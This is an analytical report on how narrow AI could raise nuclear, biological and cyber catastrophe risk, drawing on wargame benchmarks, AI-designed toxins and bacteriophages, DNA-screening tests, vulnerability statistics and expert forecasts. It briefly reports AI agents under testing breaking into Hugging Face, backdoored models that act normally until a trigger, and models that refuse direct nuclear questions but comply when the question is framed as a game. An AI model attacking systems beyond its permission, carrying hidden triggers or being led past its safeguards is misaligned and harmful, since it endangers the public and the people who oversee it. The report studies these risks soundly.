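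The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose words partly at random. Reducing the randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini, by far the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

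Inconsistency could be dangerous if officials choose the answer they like. If a model has a 20 percent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time someone asks about a crisis, an official who asks about it five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting that advice at least once. Someone who already favoured a threat could then present that answer as independent support.

Restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended avoiding escalation more often than any other model, but it advised countries not to cooperate with arms-control agreements in 69 percent of responses. Models could choose only between cooperating and refusing, which may have exaggerated the opposition. In a small follow-up test that let models reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

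### Changing the country, the wording or the language

How often the models chose nuclear options depended heavily on which country they were advising. The average across models was 31.1 percent for North Korea, 19.9 percent for Pakistan, 16.9 percent for Russia, 12.3 percent for China and 9.6 percent for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option 55 percent of the time for North Korea and 12.6 percent for the United States. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often for North Korea.

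These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than errors. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But a model could also have picked up stereotypes from its training data, and the benchmark cannot distinguish stereotypes from knowledge of policy.

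The distinction would matter if American planners asked a model to play North Korea in an exercise. On these figures, the model would threaten or use nuclear weapons about three times as often as when it played the United States. If that rate was exaggerated, the planners might overestimate the chance of a North Korean attack and become more willing to strike first.

Wording had a smaller effect. In some versions of the scenarios, the researchers added that the situation threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options chosen from 15.8 to 24.0 percent for DeepSeek, from 12.8 to 17.0 percent for GPT-5.2, and from 20.9 to 25.0 percent for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. When the added sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek became significantly more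 likely to choose a nuclear option.

The benchmark is entirely in English, and a model's recommendations can depend on the language used. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same fictional crisis and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the decision was a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is therefore weak evidence about what it would do in a wargame.

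### Why the two studies of 2026 differ

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference in their results cannot be due only to using different models. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 of its nearly 30,000 responses about escalation. In Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of individual choices. An average game contained about 31 choices, counting both players. If each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. But this cannot explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because at one chance in 10,000 per choice, only about 0.3 percent of games would include nuclear use.

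Task design probably explains much of the rest. In the game, a player that held back could lose territory, face escalation by its rival and then reach a deadline with no time to recover. The benchmark had no penalty for recommending restraint and gave the model no information about what happened next. Its strongest wording was also mild compared with a story in which hesitating leads to annihilation.

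Both designs leave out pressures that real leaders face. A single question with no consequences leaves out rivals who exploit restraint, so it may make a model look safer than it would be in a long crisis. A game about territory largely ignores the results of a nuclear war, which real leaders would have to live with. Neither the 95 percent figure nor the benchmark's 2 percent ceiling on nuclear use is a good estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

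The results on concessions are easier to reconcile. The benchmark's "no escalation" option did not require a country to give anything up, so a model could choose it often and still never make a concession in Payne's game. To compare the results properly, researchers would need to offer the same concessions in both settings.

The benchmark's results on consistency are also a reason to be cautious about the game's results. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and six pairings of models, so most combinations appeared at most once. If the same model often answers the same question differently, some of those games might have ended differently if replayed. The finding that GPT-5.2 behaved differently with and without deadlines is based on several games, but the only deliberate choice of all-out war could easily have been a rare event.

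### From a model's answer to an official's decision

Neither study included an official who read the advice and decided what to do. In Payne's game the models were the leaders, and in the benchmark the researchers only recorded the recommendation. A real adviser might treat a nuclear threat as one option among several, and a president might reject it at once. But a model could influence a decision without mentioning nuclear weapons, for example by describing a rival's military exercise as preparation for an attack.

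An experiment could test this by putting experienced officials through the same simulated crisis and randomly assigning each of them advice from a model, advice from a human analyst or no advice. Differences between the groups' decisions would be more informative than the model's own choices. Jensen and colleagues also call for research on how people and models make these decisions together.

The results may also not apply to newer models. Payne expected new versions to replace the models in the study soon, and neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The 2024 experiments suggest that it is hard to predict which way such models would differ, because GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in the eight-country simulation but resembled the human experts less in the Taiwan crisis.

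A military's own system could behave differently from the models in these simulations, because it would combine a model with particular instructions, secret documents and other software. To learn how it behaves, the military would have to test it as its officers use it, and repeat the tests whenever the model or instructions changed.

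## Tests and incidents in biology and cybersecurity

An engineered virus could kill millions of people without any government deciding to go to war. A cyberattack is less likely to kill that many people by itself, but it could cut off electricity across a country or mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis. Both dangers are easier to study than nuclear war because scientists can build a harmless virus that an AI designed and see whether it works, and security companies can count the software flaws that AI finds. But this evidence covers only the first steps towards a catastrophe.

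### What a biological design tool does

A scientist gives a biological design tool a starting point or a goal, and the tool proposes new sequences or structures that fit the patterns in its training data, much as a chatbot does with text. Someone still has to know what to do with these designs. A chatbot instead gives advice, for example by explaining a scientific paper or suggesting why an experiment failed.

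*BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether language models refuse dangerous biological requests, distinguishes two dangers: chatbots could give dangerous knowledge to people who lack it, and design tools could help create proteins or organisms that do not exist in nature.

Biological design tools are easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source, so anyone could download and change them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), only 3 percent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. These figures show that developers have little control over the tools, but they don't measure how many could help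 someone make a weapon.

### Toxic molecules in six hours

The best-known test began when the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, to explain how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists had never thought about the question. To prepare, they set one of their own programs to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

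In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' criteria. These included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

The scientists made none of these molecules, so nobody knows how many are really toxic or could even be made. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the test showed how easily people could redirect a tool for designing medicines, not that the molecules were deadly.

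The test is weak evidence of a catastrophic danger. VX had existed for decades, so a government that wanted an extremely toxic chemical already had a design available. A chemical also harms only the people who come into contact with it, so killing millions would take enormous quantities. The test is more worrying as a sign of how unprepared the field was. The scientists warned that few checks would stop someone from ordering such molecules from a manufacturer. They suggested that developers offer their models through online services they can control, and that companies have a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities.

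### Whether DNA suppliers would notice

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains the weakness of this approach by comparing a protein to a sentence. Just as a writer can reword a sentence without changing its meaning, an AI may be able to rewrite a protein so that it looks unfamiliar but still does the same thing.

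Microsoft researchers and several partners used AI tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, then tested whether the programs that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would detect them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a 2024 account of the work by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that some of the programs could not reliably detect the variants. The team then worked with suppliers and software makers to update the programs, which afterward caught an average of 97 percent of the variants that computer analysis had rated as more likely to work. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

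The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so some of the variants that got through may have been harmless. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, said that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The updates address only the weakness the researchers looked for, and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, asked what other weaknesses have yet to be found.

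Future screening may have to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft chief scientific officer who led the project, imagines screening software that receives regular security updates, as Windows does. The researchers withheld some of their data and asked a non-profit to decide who had a legitimate reason to see it.

Attempts to buy dangerous DNA seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a major supplier, told WBHM that his company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He thinks the number of people who really want to misuse DNA may be close to zero. This makes frequent attacks unlikely, but a single successful one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Screening of DNA orders is largely voluntary. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins want the law to require it, according to Xinhua's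 *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

### Viruses that a genome model designed

A whole virus is harder to design than a single protein because all its genes have to work together. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

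The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The scientists used Evo, a pair of models trained on the DNA of many forms of life. Zimmer (2026) reports that Evo generated 700,000 possible genomes. The scientists chose the most promising and built 285, of which 16 produced working viruses. Three of these outcompeted the natural virus the scientists had based the designs on. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains*, combinations of the new viruses also overcame two strains of bacteria that resisted the natural virus. Doctors might eventually use such combinations against infections that antibiotics cannot cure.

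Of the genomes the scientists built, about 5.6 percent worked. But Simon Jackson of Waikato University pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, which suggests that evolution improved on the AI's designs. If only the unmutated viruses count, the success rate was about 3 percent.

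The scientists had also chosen an easy case. The natural virus has only 11 genes, and biologists have studied it for nearly a century, so the team knew what a promising design should look like. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that the new viruses are more than 90 percent similar to known ones. Nobody yet knows whether Evo would do as well with other groups of viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* rightly says that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

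As a precaution, Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. Inglesby and Hanke call this commendable, but warn in a commentary quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists* that other people could partly undo it. It is unclear how easily or how completely they could do so. Anyone can download Evo 2, the newer of the two models.

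Experts disagree about how worried to be. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thinks the danger is lower than that of ordinary chatbots because someone has to test each design in a laboratory, and most designs fail. *From prompts to genomes* also argues that the bottleneck is now producing a sequence that can function, rather than one that is only plausible. But a low success rate in 2025 is not a permanent safeguard. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses is improving, or whether early signs would leave a year to prepare or only six months.

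### From a design to mass casualties

A virus design on a computer is harmless by itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that someone must turn the design into physical genetic material, assemble that material correctly and test the result, and that each stage is a chance to reduce the risk. The table adds the steps that would follow in an attack.

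| Step | What a design tool contributes | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus or toxin | Possibly most of the work | Limits on training data and on access to models |
| Obtaining the genetic material | Nothing, though an unfamiliar design may be harder to screen | Screening of orders |
| Making something that works | Better designs may mean fewer failures | Laboratory oversight |
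| Learning how it would behave in people | Predictions at most | Laboratory oversight |
| Causing mass harm before others can respond | Nothing beyond the design itself | Disease monitoring, vaccines and treatments |

Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each of the five steps, and so about a 3 percent chance of completing them all. A tool that made the design step certain would double this to about 6 percent, but most attempts would still fail at one of the other steps. The tool would help a skilled government laboratory much more if the laboratory could already manage everything except the design.

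An attacker might also not need a new design. Brian Hie, who leads the Evo work, argues in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that existing pathogens are a greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that AI tools improve defences against natural pandemics and deliberate attacks.

His argument is convincing for most attacks, but less so for the worst ones. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, so a virus can cause a catastrophe. AI might add the danger of a virus for which no vaccine or treatment exists. Inglesby and Hanke fear that AI-designed pathogens could spread in ways that existing countermeasures cannot contain, and say scientists should not try to generate such genomes. No public evidence shows that a design tool could produce such a virus, and an attacker could not be sure from a computer's prediction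 how a new virus would spread among people. A biological catastrophe without AGI is therefore plausible, but the tests so far do not establish how likely it is.

In July 2026, the US National Institutes of Health announced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful, but it does not forbid scientists to generate viral DNA on a computer unless the work involves an "entity of concern". Hanke told Zimmer that experts have no agreed way to judge whether a virus that has never existed is dangerous.

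### The surge in software flaws

AI has already had a much larger practical effect on cybersecurity than on biology. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that could let an attacker steal data or take control of a computer, and exploiting it means using it in an attack. The number of vulnerabilities made public each month doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, according to Google figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

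Attackers have exploited a small share of the vulnerabilities that people found with help from AI. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 of these vulnerabilities and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that VulnCheck's overall share was 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Clubic gave nearly the same share in November.

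If attackers exploit a constant share of vulnerabilities, attacks still increase as the total grows. At 1.4 percent, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 vulnerabilities and 1,400 of 100,000. The companies disagree about how much exploitation has grown. VulnCheck found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10 percent while the number published rose by 45 percent. Google counted an average of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up about 70 percent from 10.5 in 2025. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 in six months, or about 80 a month, so the two companies are clearly measuring different things.

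The share of AI-found vulnerabilities that are exploited may also rise, because many of them are new and attackers need time. VulnCheck put the median delay between a vulnerability's publication and its first known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Some attackers are much faster. After an AI system discovered a serious flaw in widely used remote-access software, one group exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

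AI-found vulnerabilities also tend to be more serious. Google judged that half of them would let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's computer, compared with 26 percent of other vulnerabilities. Much of the difference is probably because researchers direct AI at the most important software, so it does not show that AI is naturally better at finding dangerous flaws.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

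Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that its Project Glasswing had used Claude to find about 23,000 possible software flaws. By midyear, VulnCheck counted only 126 with an entry in the standard public catalogue, and attackers had exploited one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that in November the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the remaining reports may be minor or mistaken, but someone has to check each one.

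Large companies have been able to fix flaws faster. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier. A volunteer who maintains a free program cannot do the same, and a power company may have to shut down equipment before it can update the software. Publishing a fix also alerts attackers to the flaw. Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI helps attackers study the fixes.

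Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the analysis, concludes that the leading AI models are, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers. That is probably true of software whose makers find and fix flaws before anyone else knows about them, but it may not be for old industrial equipment that owners rarely update.

Attackers also have to do much more than find a flaw. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that intruders had used its models to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an attack, while people made only the most important decisions. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish, partly because models lost track of long tasks. But in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator,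 found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Even so, no known cyberattack has come close to killing millions of people. To do that directly, attackers would probably have to disable electricity, water or other essential services across a very large area for weeks, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, rose by 87 percent in a year. But according to the report, AI was probably a minor cause of such increases, and criminals who want money have little reason to cause a country's collapse.

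### Breaking into warning and command systems

A cyberattack could kill far more people by helping to start a nuclear war. Intruders could make a warning system show missiles that do not exist. They could also break into a communications network and cut leaders off from their forces during a crisis, and the leaders might take the silence as the start of an attack.

An intruder could also cause panic without damaging anything. Suppose a government discovers foreign software in the network that carries its launch orders. The intruder may only have wanted to spy, but the government cannot be sure that its missiles would still receive an order to retaliate, and it might feel pressure to launch them while it still can. The *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargames suggested that governments would be tempted to carry out such intrusions.

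It would be difficult for an intruder to fake a convincing attack. Officers would probably dismiss a false warning, as they did those from a faulty chip in 1980, unless the intruder made several separate systems show the same believable attack at once.

Isolation is another protection, because an attacker cannot reach a computer over the internet if it isn't connected. But isolation can fail. Around 2010, the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Experts with a great deal of time and intelligence built Stuxnet without AI.

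The age of nuclear systems can also help protect them. One of the computer systems that coordinated American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks in 2019. Few hackers have experience with such equipment, and AI has had little chance to learn about it. Governments also keep the code of their nuclear systems secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are especially good at finding flaws in publicly available code, and that success in tests where they can read a program's code does not reliably carry over to cases where they cannot.

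But old equipment breaks down, and spare parts and people who can repair it may be hard to find. Governments therefore have to replace it eventually, probably with systems that have more connections and more ordinary commercial software, which AI is much better at working with. If the new systems include machine learning, an attacker could also try to tamper with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a particular situation arises. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has shown that an outsider could do this to a system in use.

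### Forged voices and videos

Attackers could also mislead leaders without breaking into a military network. Fraudsters already use AI-generated videos to pass identity checks. In a crisis, someone could publish a fake video of a president announcing an attack or imitate a general's voice on the phone, and the forgery would only need to go undetected until somebody acted on it.

In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was fictitious, and the dispute ended there. The hoax didn't require AI, but a realistic AI-generated video might have been harder to dismiss.

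The best-known wartime deepfake failed. In March 2022, hackers spread a crude video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Zelensky quickly denied it. Ukraine had also prepared its people for such a forgery, which a government can do if it expects one.

A fake video or telephone call is very unlikely to trigger a missile launch by itself, because crews require coded orders and leaders can check reports with their own intelligence services. The public has no such services, so forged evidence of a massacre could create strong pressure for retaliation even if the government knew it was false. Warning labels may not help much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that labelling AI-generated content has not made it less manipulative, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive.

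A forgery could also make a false alarm more convincing. In the earlier warning-system example, a peacetime alarm meant about a 1 percent chance of a real attack. If a fake video had already made leaders think an attack was ten times as likely, they would put the chance at about 9 percent after the same alarm.

Forgeries can also do harm by leading people to doubt what is real. A leader who knows how easily AI can copy a voice might reject a genuine call from a rival explaining that a missile launch was an accident. A hotline would therefore need a way for callers to prove who they are.

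### Specialised models and broad ones

The two-part test for narrow AI covers what the AI added and whether a system built for one task could have supplied it. In all three biological studies, specialised models produced the designs. The drug company's program needed no information about people or politics, and Evo models DNA sequences but cannot plan an attack. If such a tool ever supplied the missing part of a catastrophic weapon, the danger would not have depended on general intelligence.

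A model's breadth matters more in laboratory work. The Stanford team knew how to choose, build and test Evo's designs, and an attacker without that knowledge would need help. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who studies biosecurity, told Pappas that future AI agents might coach non-experts. Researchers are already testing how well language models can operate protein-design tools. A narrow tool alone could therefore make a skilled government laboratory more dangerous, but an amateur would gain more from a broad model that could also use the narrow tool.

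Most of the leading AI systems in cybersecurity are broad. Claude can find flaws partly because it has learned a lot about programming, and people also use it for thousands of unrelated tasks. But finding flaws does not require such breadth. In a competition organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one system that combined AI with conventional security tools found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted. Carrying out a whole intrusion does require it, because the attacker must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore evidence about broad AI, not narrow AI. A convincing deepfake needs only a model that generates video or speech, as long as a person decides what to fake and when to release it.

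This difference affects which safeguards are practical. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), is less worried about ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude than about specialised models trained on certain virus data. She and her colleagues propose restricting only that data and leaving most biological data open. A similar approach would be much harder in cybersecurity, because a model has to be able to find software flaws to repair them.

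## Expert estimates and scenario studies

Nobody can run a trial of a nuclear war or a deadly epidemic, so researchers have also asked experts what they expect. Some experts gave probabilities, and others met to work through imagined crises. Experts can draw on knowledge that rarely appears in print, such as how officials behave under pressure, but they can also make the same mistakes as each other.

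### The RAND workshops of 2017

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Many participants in the first were RAND researchers. The second brought together AI researchers and nuclear-weapons experts from the US national laboratories, and the third included officials from the Army, the State Department and the defence secretary's office.

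*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) concentrates on AI that far exceeds people at many tasks but still makes mistakes and remains worse than people at some. In today's terms, this AI is broad but not general. The paper sets aside two extreme futures, one in which AI research stalls and little changes, and another in which a superintelligence saves or destroys humanity regardless of nuclear strategy.

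The first worked example was the hunt for mobile launchers. A RAND model estimated how many weapons an attacker would need to be confident of destroying one launcher that could drive away while the weapons were in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton submarine-launched warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by, and if the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work.

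Even with AI, an attacker would have to move its weapons near the launchers, and the defender might see them coming and fire first. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which would be much easier to verify than limits on software.

The participants disagreed about whether AI could track the launchers. One group, mostly nuclear experts, thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that learn to produce convincing fakes, concluded that defenders could use similar methods to fool the tracker.

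The second example was an AI that advises leaders on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any person, and that commanders would then trust its advice at least as much as a human adviser's. That trust could be misplaced, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from and an enemy would try to deceive the system. For example, an enemy might attack because it believed it had found a pattern of missile launches that the AI would classify as harmless.

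Some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence such decisions, while others could easily picture growing comfortable with it. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea. A reliable adviser could also prevent human errors. In the most optimistic version, a government would share its adviser's algorithm with its rival, so that both sides would know which actions would lead to escalation. But the rival could then safely do anything short of those actions.

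### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' opinions into three groups. "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks were too hard for AI. They believed that judging when to escalate takes such broad understanding that a computer that outperformed people at it would outperform them at everything. This is a nuclear version of the argument that catastrophe requires general intelligence, and it has the same weakness, which is that an AI adviser that people trust can cause a disaster without outperforming them.

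"Alarmists" thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or at least make governments fear that they were, and many wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions entirely. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an opponent can fool AI, which they thought could help or harm stability. A country that can fool its rival's launcher-tracking software has less to fear from a first strike, but a country that thinks it can fool its rival's warning system may be tempted to strike first.

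Despite these differences, the participants agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040. Even if AI didn't make a nuclear war winnable, modest progress could be enough if it made a government doubt that it could retaliate. Geist and Lohn thought a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that worked. Participants expected the riskiest period to come just after AI gained a new ability, before anyone understood its limits.

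Nine years later, the Subversionists' view has held up best. They expected AI to remain easy to fool for a long time, and researchers still have no defence that stops every attack. The Complacents have been right so far about launchers, since decoys and cover still work. But AI advisers arrived much sooner than the workshops expected, and by 2024 researchers were testing chatbots in simulated crises. The Alarmists' fear of hasty adoption fits the rapid spread of AI in conventional targeting better than it fits what governments have disclosed about nuclear command.

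The workshops were less successful at predicting arms control. Several AI researchers suggested that governments could control AI through the small number of factories that make advanced chips, but many other participants were sceptical. The United States has since restricted chip sales to China, but to stay ahead rather than as part of an agreement.

The main prediction is still untested, because 2040 is 14 years away. It also depended on weapons changing slowly while AI changed quickly. OpenAI imagines a future in which AI advances military science by a century every decade. Before the last of the new class of American missile submarines had first gone on patrol, science would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of such a submarine's life. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting AI as powerful, and it does not predict when this might happen. But if anything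 like it did, forces designed to stay hidden for decades could become much easier to find.

### Guest's 30 percent

Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities went further than the workshops and gave a number. He thinks nuclear war is about 30 percent more likely over the next 30 years than it would be if none of his four routes had any effect. This is a relative increase. If the chance would otherwise be 10 percent, it becomes 13 percent, and his rough split between the routes gives these results:

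| Route | Share of the increase | Added chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened second strike | 45% | 1.35 percentage points |
| Delegated launch authority | 30% | 0.90 points |
| Degraded information | 20% | 0.60 points |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | 5% | 0.15 points |
| Total | 100% | 3 points |

The 10 percent baseline is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Narrow AI would add 0.3 percentage points to a baseline of 1 percent and 9 points to a baseline of 30 percent.

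Guest calls the numbers subjective and says he did no formal modelling. He did most of the reading in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, for a post that sketches possible research projects. His estimate also covers only ways AI could raise the risk, so the net effect would be smaller if AI also prevents many false alarms.

He also doubts several of the mechanisms. He gives the most weight to a weakened second strike, but tentatively thinks AI is unlikely to undermine deterrence in the ways people describe. These views are compatible if the danger comes mainly from leaders who wrongly believe their missiles are exposed, or from a small chance that he is mistaken. He notes that senior officials at Stockholm International Peace Research Institute workshops seemed to think it would be crazy to let a machine decide on a launch, though they may have had reasons to hide their real views.

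Autonomous weapons get only 5 percent partly because they are most useful where communications are poor, so a clash between them would be slow to reach any system connected to nuclear forces. That makes a sudden escalation from drones to nuclear missiles hard to imagine.

Guest assumes that no transformative AI arrives. In 2022 this was a natural way to isolate the effect of narrow AI, but by late 2026 it excludes a future that many people consider likely.

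### Studies of how a crisis could go wrong

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on six roundtables and other meetings with experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity and military affairs. More than 300 people attended its workshops. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the project and helped run it.

The study treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI could increase all three by giving attackers new abilities, adding weak points to military systems and leaving less time to contain a mistake. If it raised each by 10 percent, total risk would rise by about 33 percent, and cutting vulnerability by a quarter would then cancel the increase. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that governments can reduce the risk without stopping AI progress. The federation does not present the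 formula as a precise model, and nobody knows how to measure most of the inputs.

The paper identifies four mechanisms that could undermine nuclear stability: misread signals, shorter decision times, links between different kinds of warfare, and irreversible actions. These could easily combine. Suppose a malfunctioning program reports that a rival is interfering with a country's satellites. The country's officers have only minutes to respond, so they attack a radar station they think is responsible. The rival also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, and takes the attack as the start of a first strike.

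The Federation of American Scientists considers shorter decision times the most important of the four, whereas Guest ranks a weakened second-strike capability highest. The two are connected, because a government that trusts its missiles to survive an attack can take longer to decide how to respond. But if the federation is right, secure missiles are not enough when officers feel they must act as fast as their software.

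It treats nuclear terrorism as a smaller concern. AI is unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon soon, but it might help them plan an attack with a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. Such an attack could cause panic and serious economic damage while killing few people immediately, so it would fall far short of a catastrophe in which millions die.

In a study for Britain's foreign ministry, RAND's European branch examined conventional military command and control (C2), the process by which commanders direct their forces. *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) looks at how several trends interact, including AI, the growing use of commercial satellites and cloud computing, and the spread of false information.

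On balance, RAND found these trends "potentially destabilising". A command network with many separate parts is harder to destroy, which strengthens deterrence. But the dangers of opaque software, pressure to decide quickly and dependence on companies that the military does not control may outweigh this benefit. Disrupting an enemy's command system is also easier than taking control of it, and in a crisis, disruption could leave a government unsure whether it could still retaliate. RAND thinks shared research, technical standards and crisis hotlines are more realistic remedies than a binding treaty.

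A separate RAND study for the same ministry used five scenarios to examine deliberate attacks on AI in armed forces and essential infrastructure. It found that victims might be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction or identify who was responsible. Nuclear and conventional forces often share communications, so an attacker could accidentally disrupt nuclear command. Even the belief that Britain's AI is easy to attack could make British defence less credible to enemies and allies.

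The Subversionists of 2017 were more hopeful about some of these attacks. Fooling a program that hunts for launchers can protect a country's ability to retaliate, but fooling a warning system can start a war. A general ban on attacking military AI would therefore prohibit stabilising attacks along with dangerous ones.

An attacker may not need to fool the software. In a scenario study for NATO, the Atlantic Council points out that armed forces can also attack the data centres, cables and satellites that military AI relies on. Shielding cheap drones would increase their weight and cost and reduce the time they can stay in the air.

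Scenarios like these can reveal chains of events that nobody has prepared for. But readers can easily mistake a detailed scenario for a likely one, and researchers who look for ways AI could cause trouble will usually find some.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Expert estimates are more detailed for biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The questions concerned large language models, which are broad systems, rather than specialised biological design tools.

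The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher one.

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

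Experts thought that safeguards would help a great deal. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent. In that same scenario, it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from tricking models into ignoring their rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

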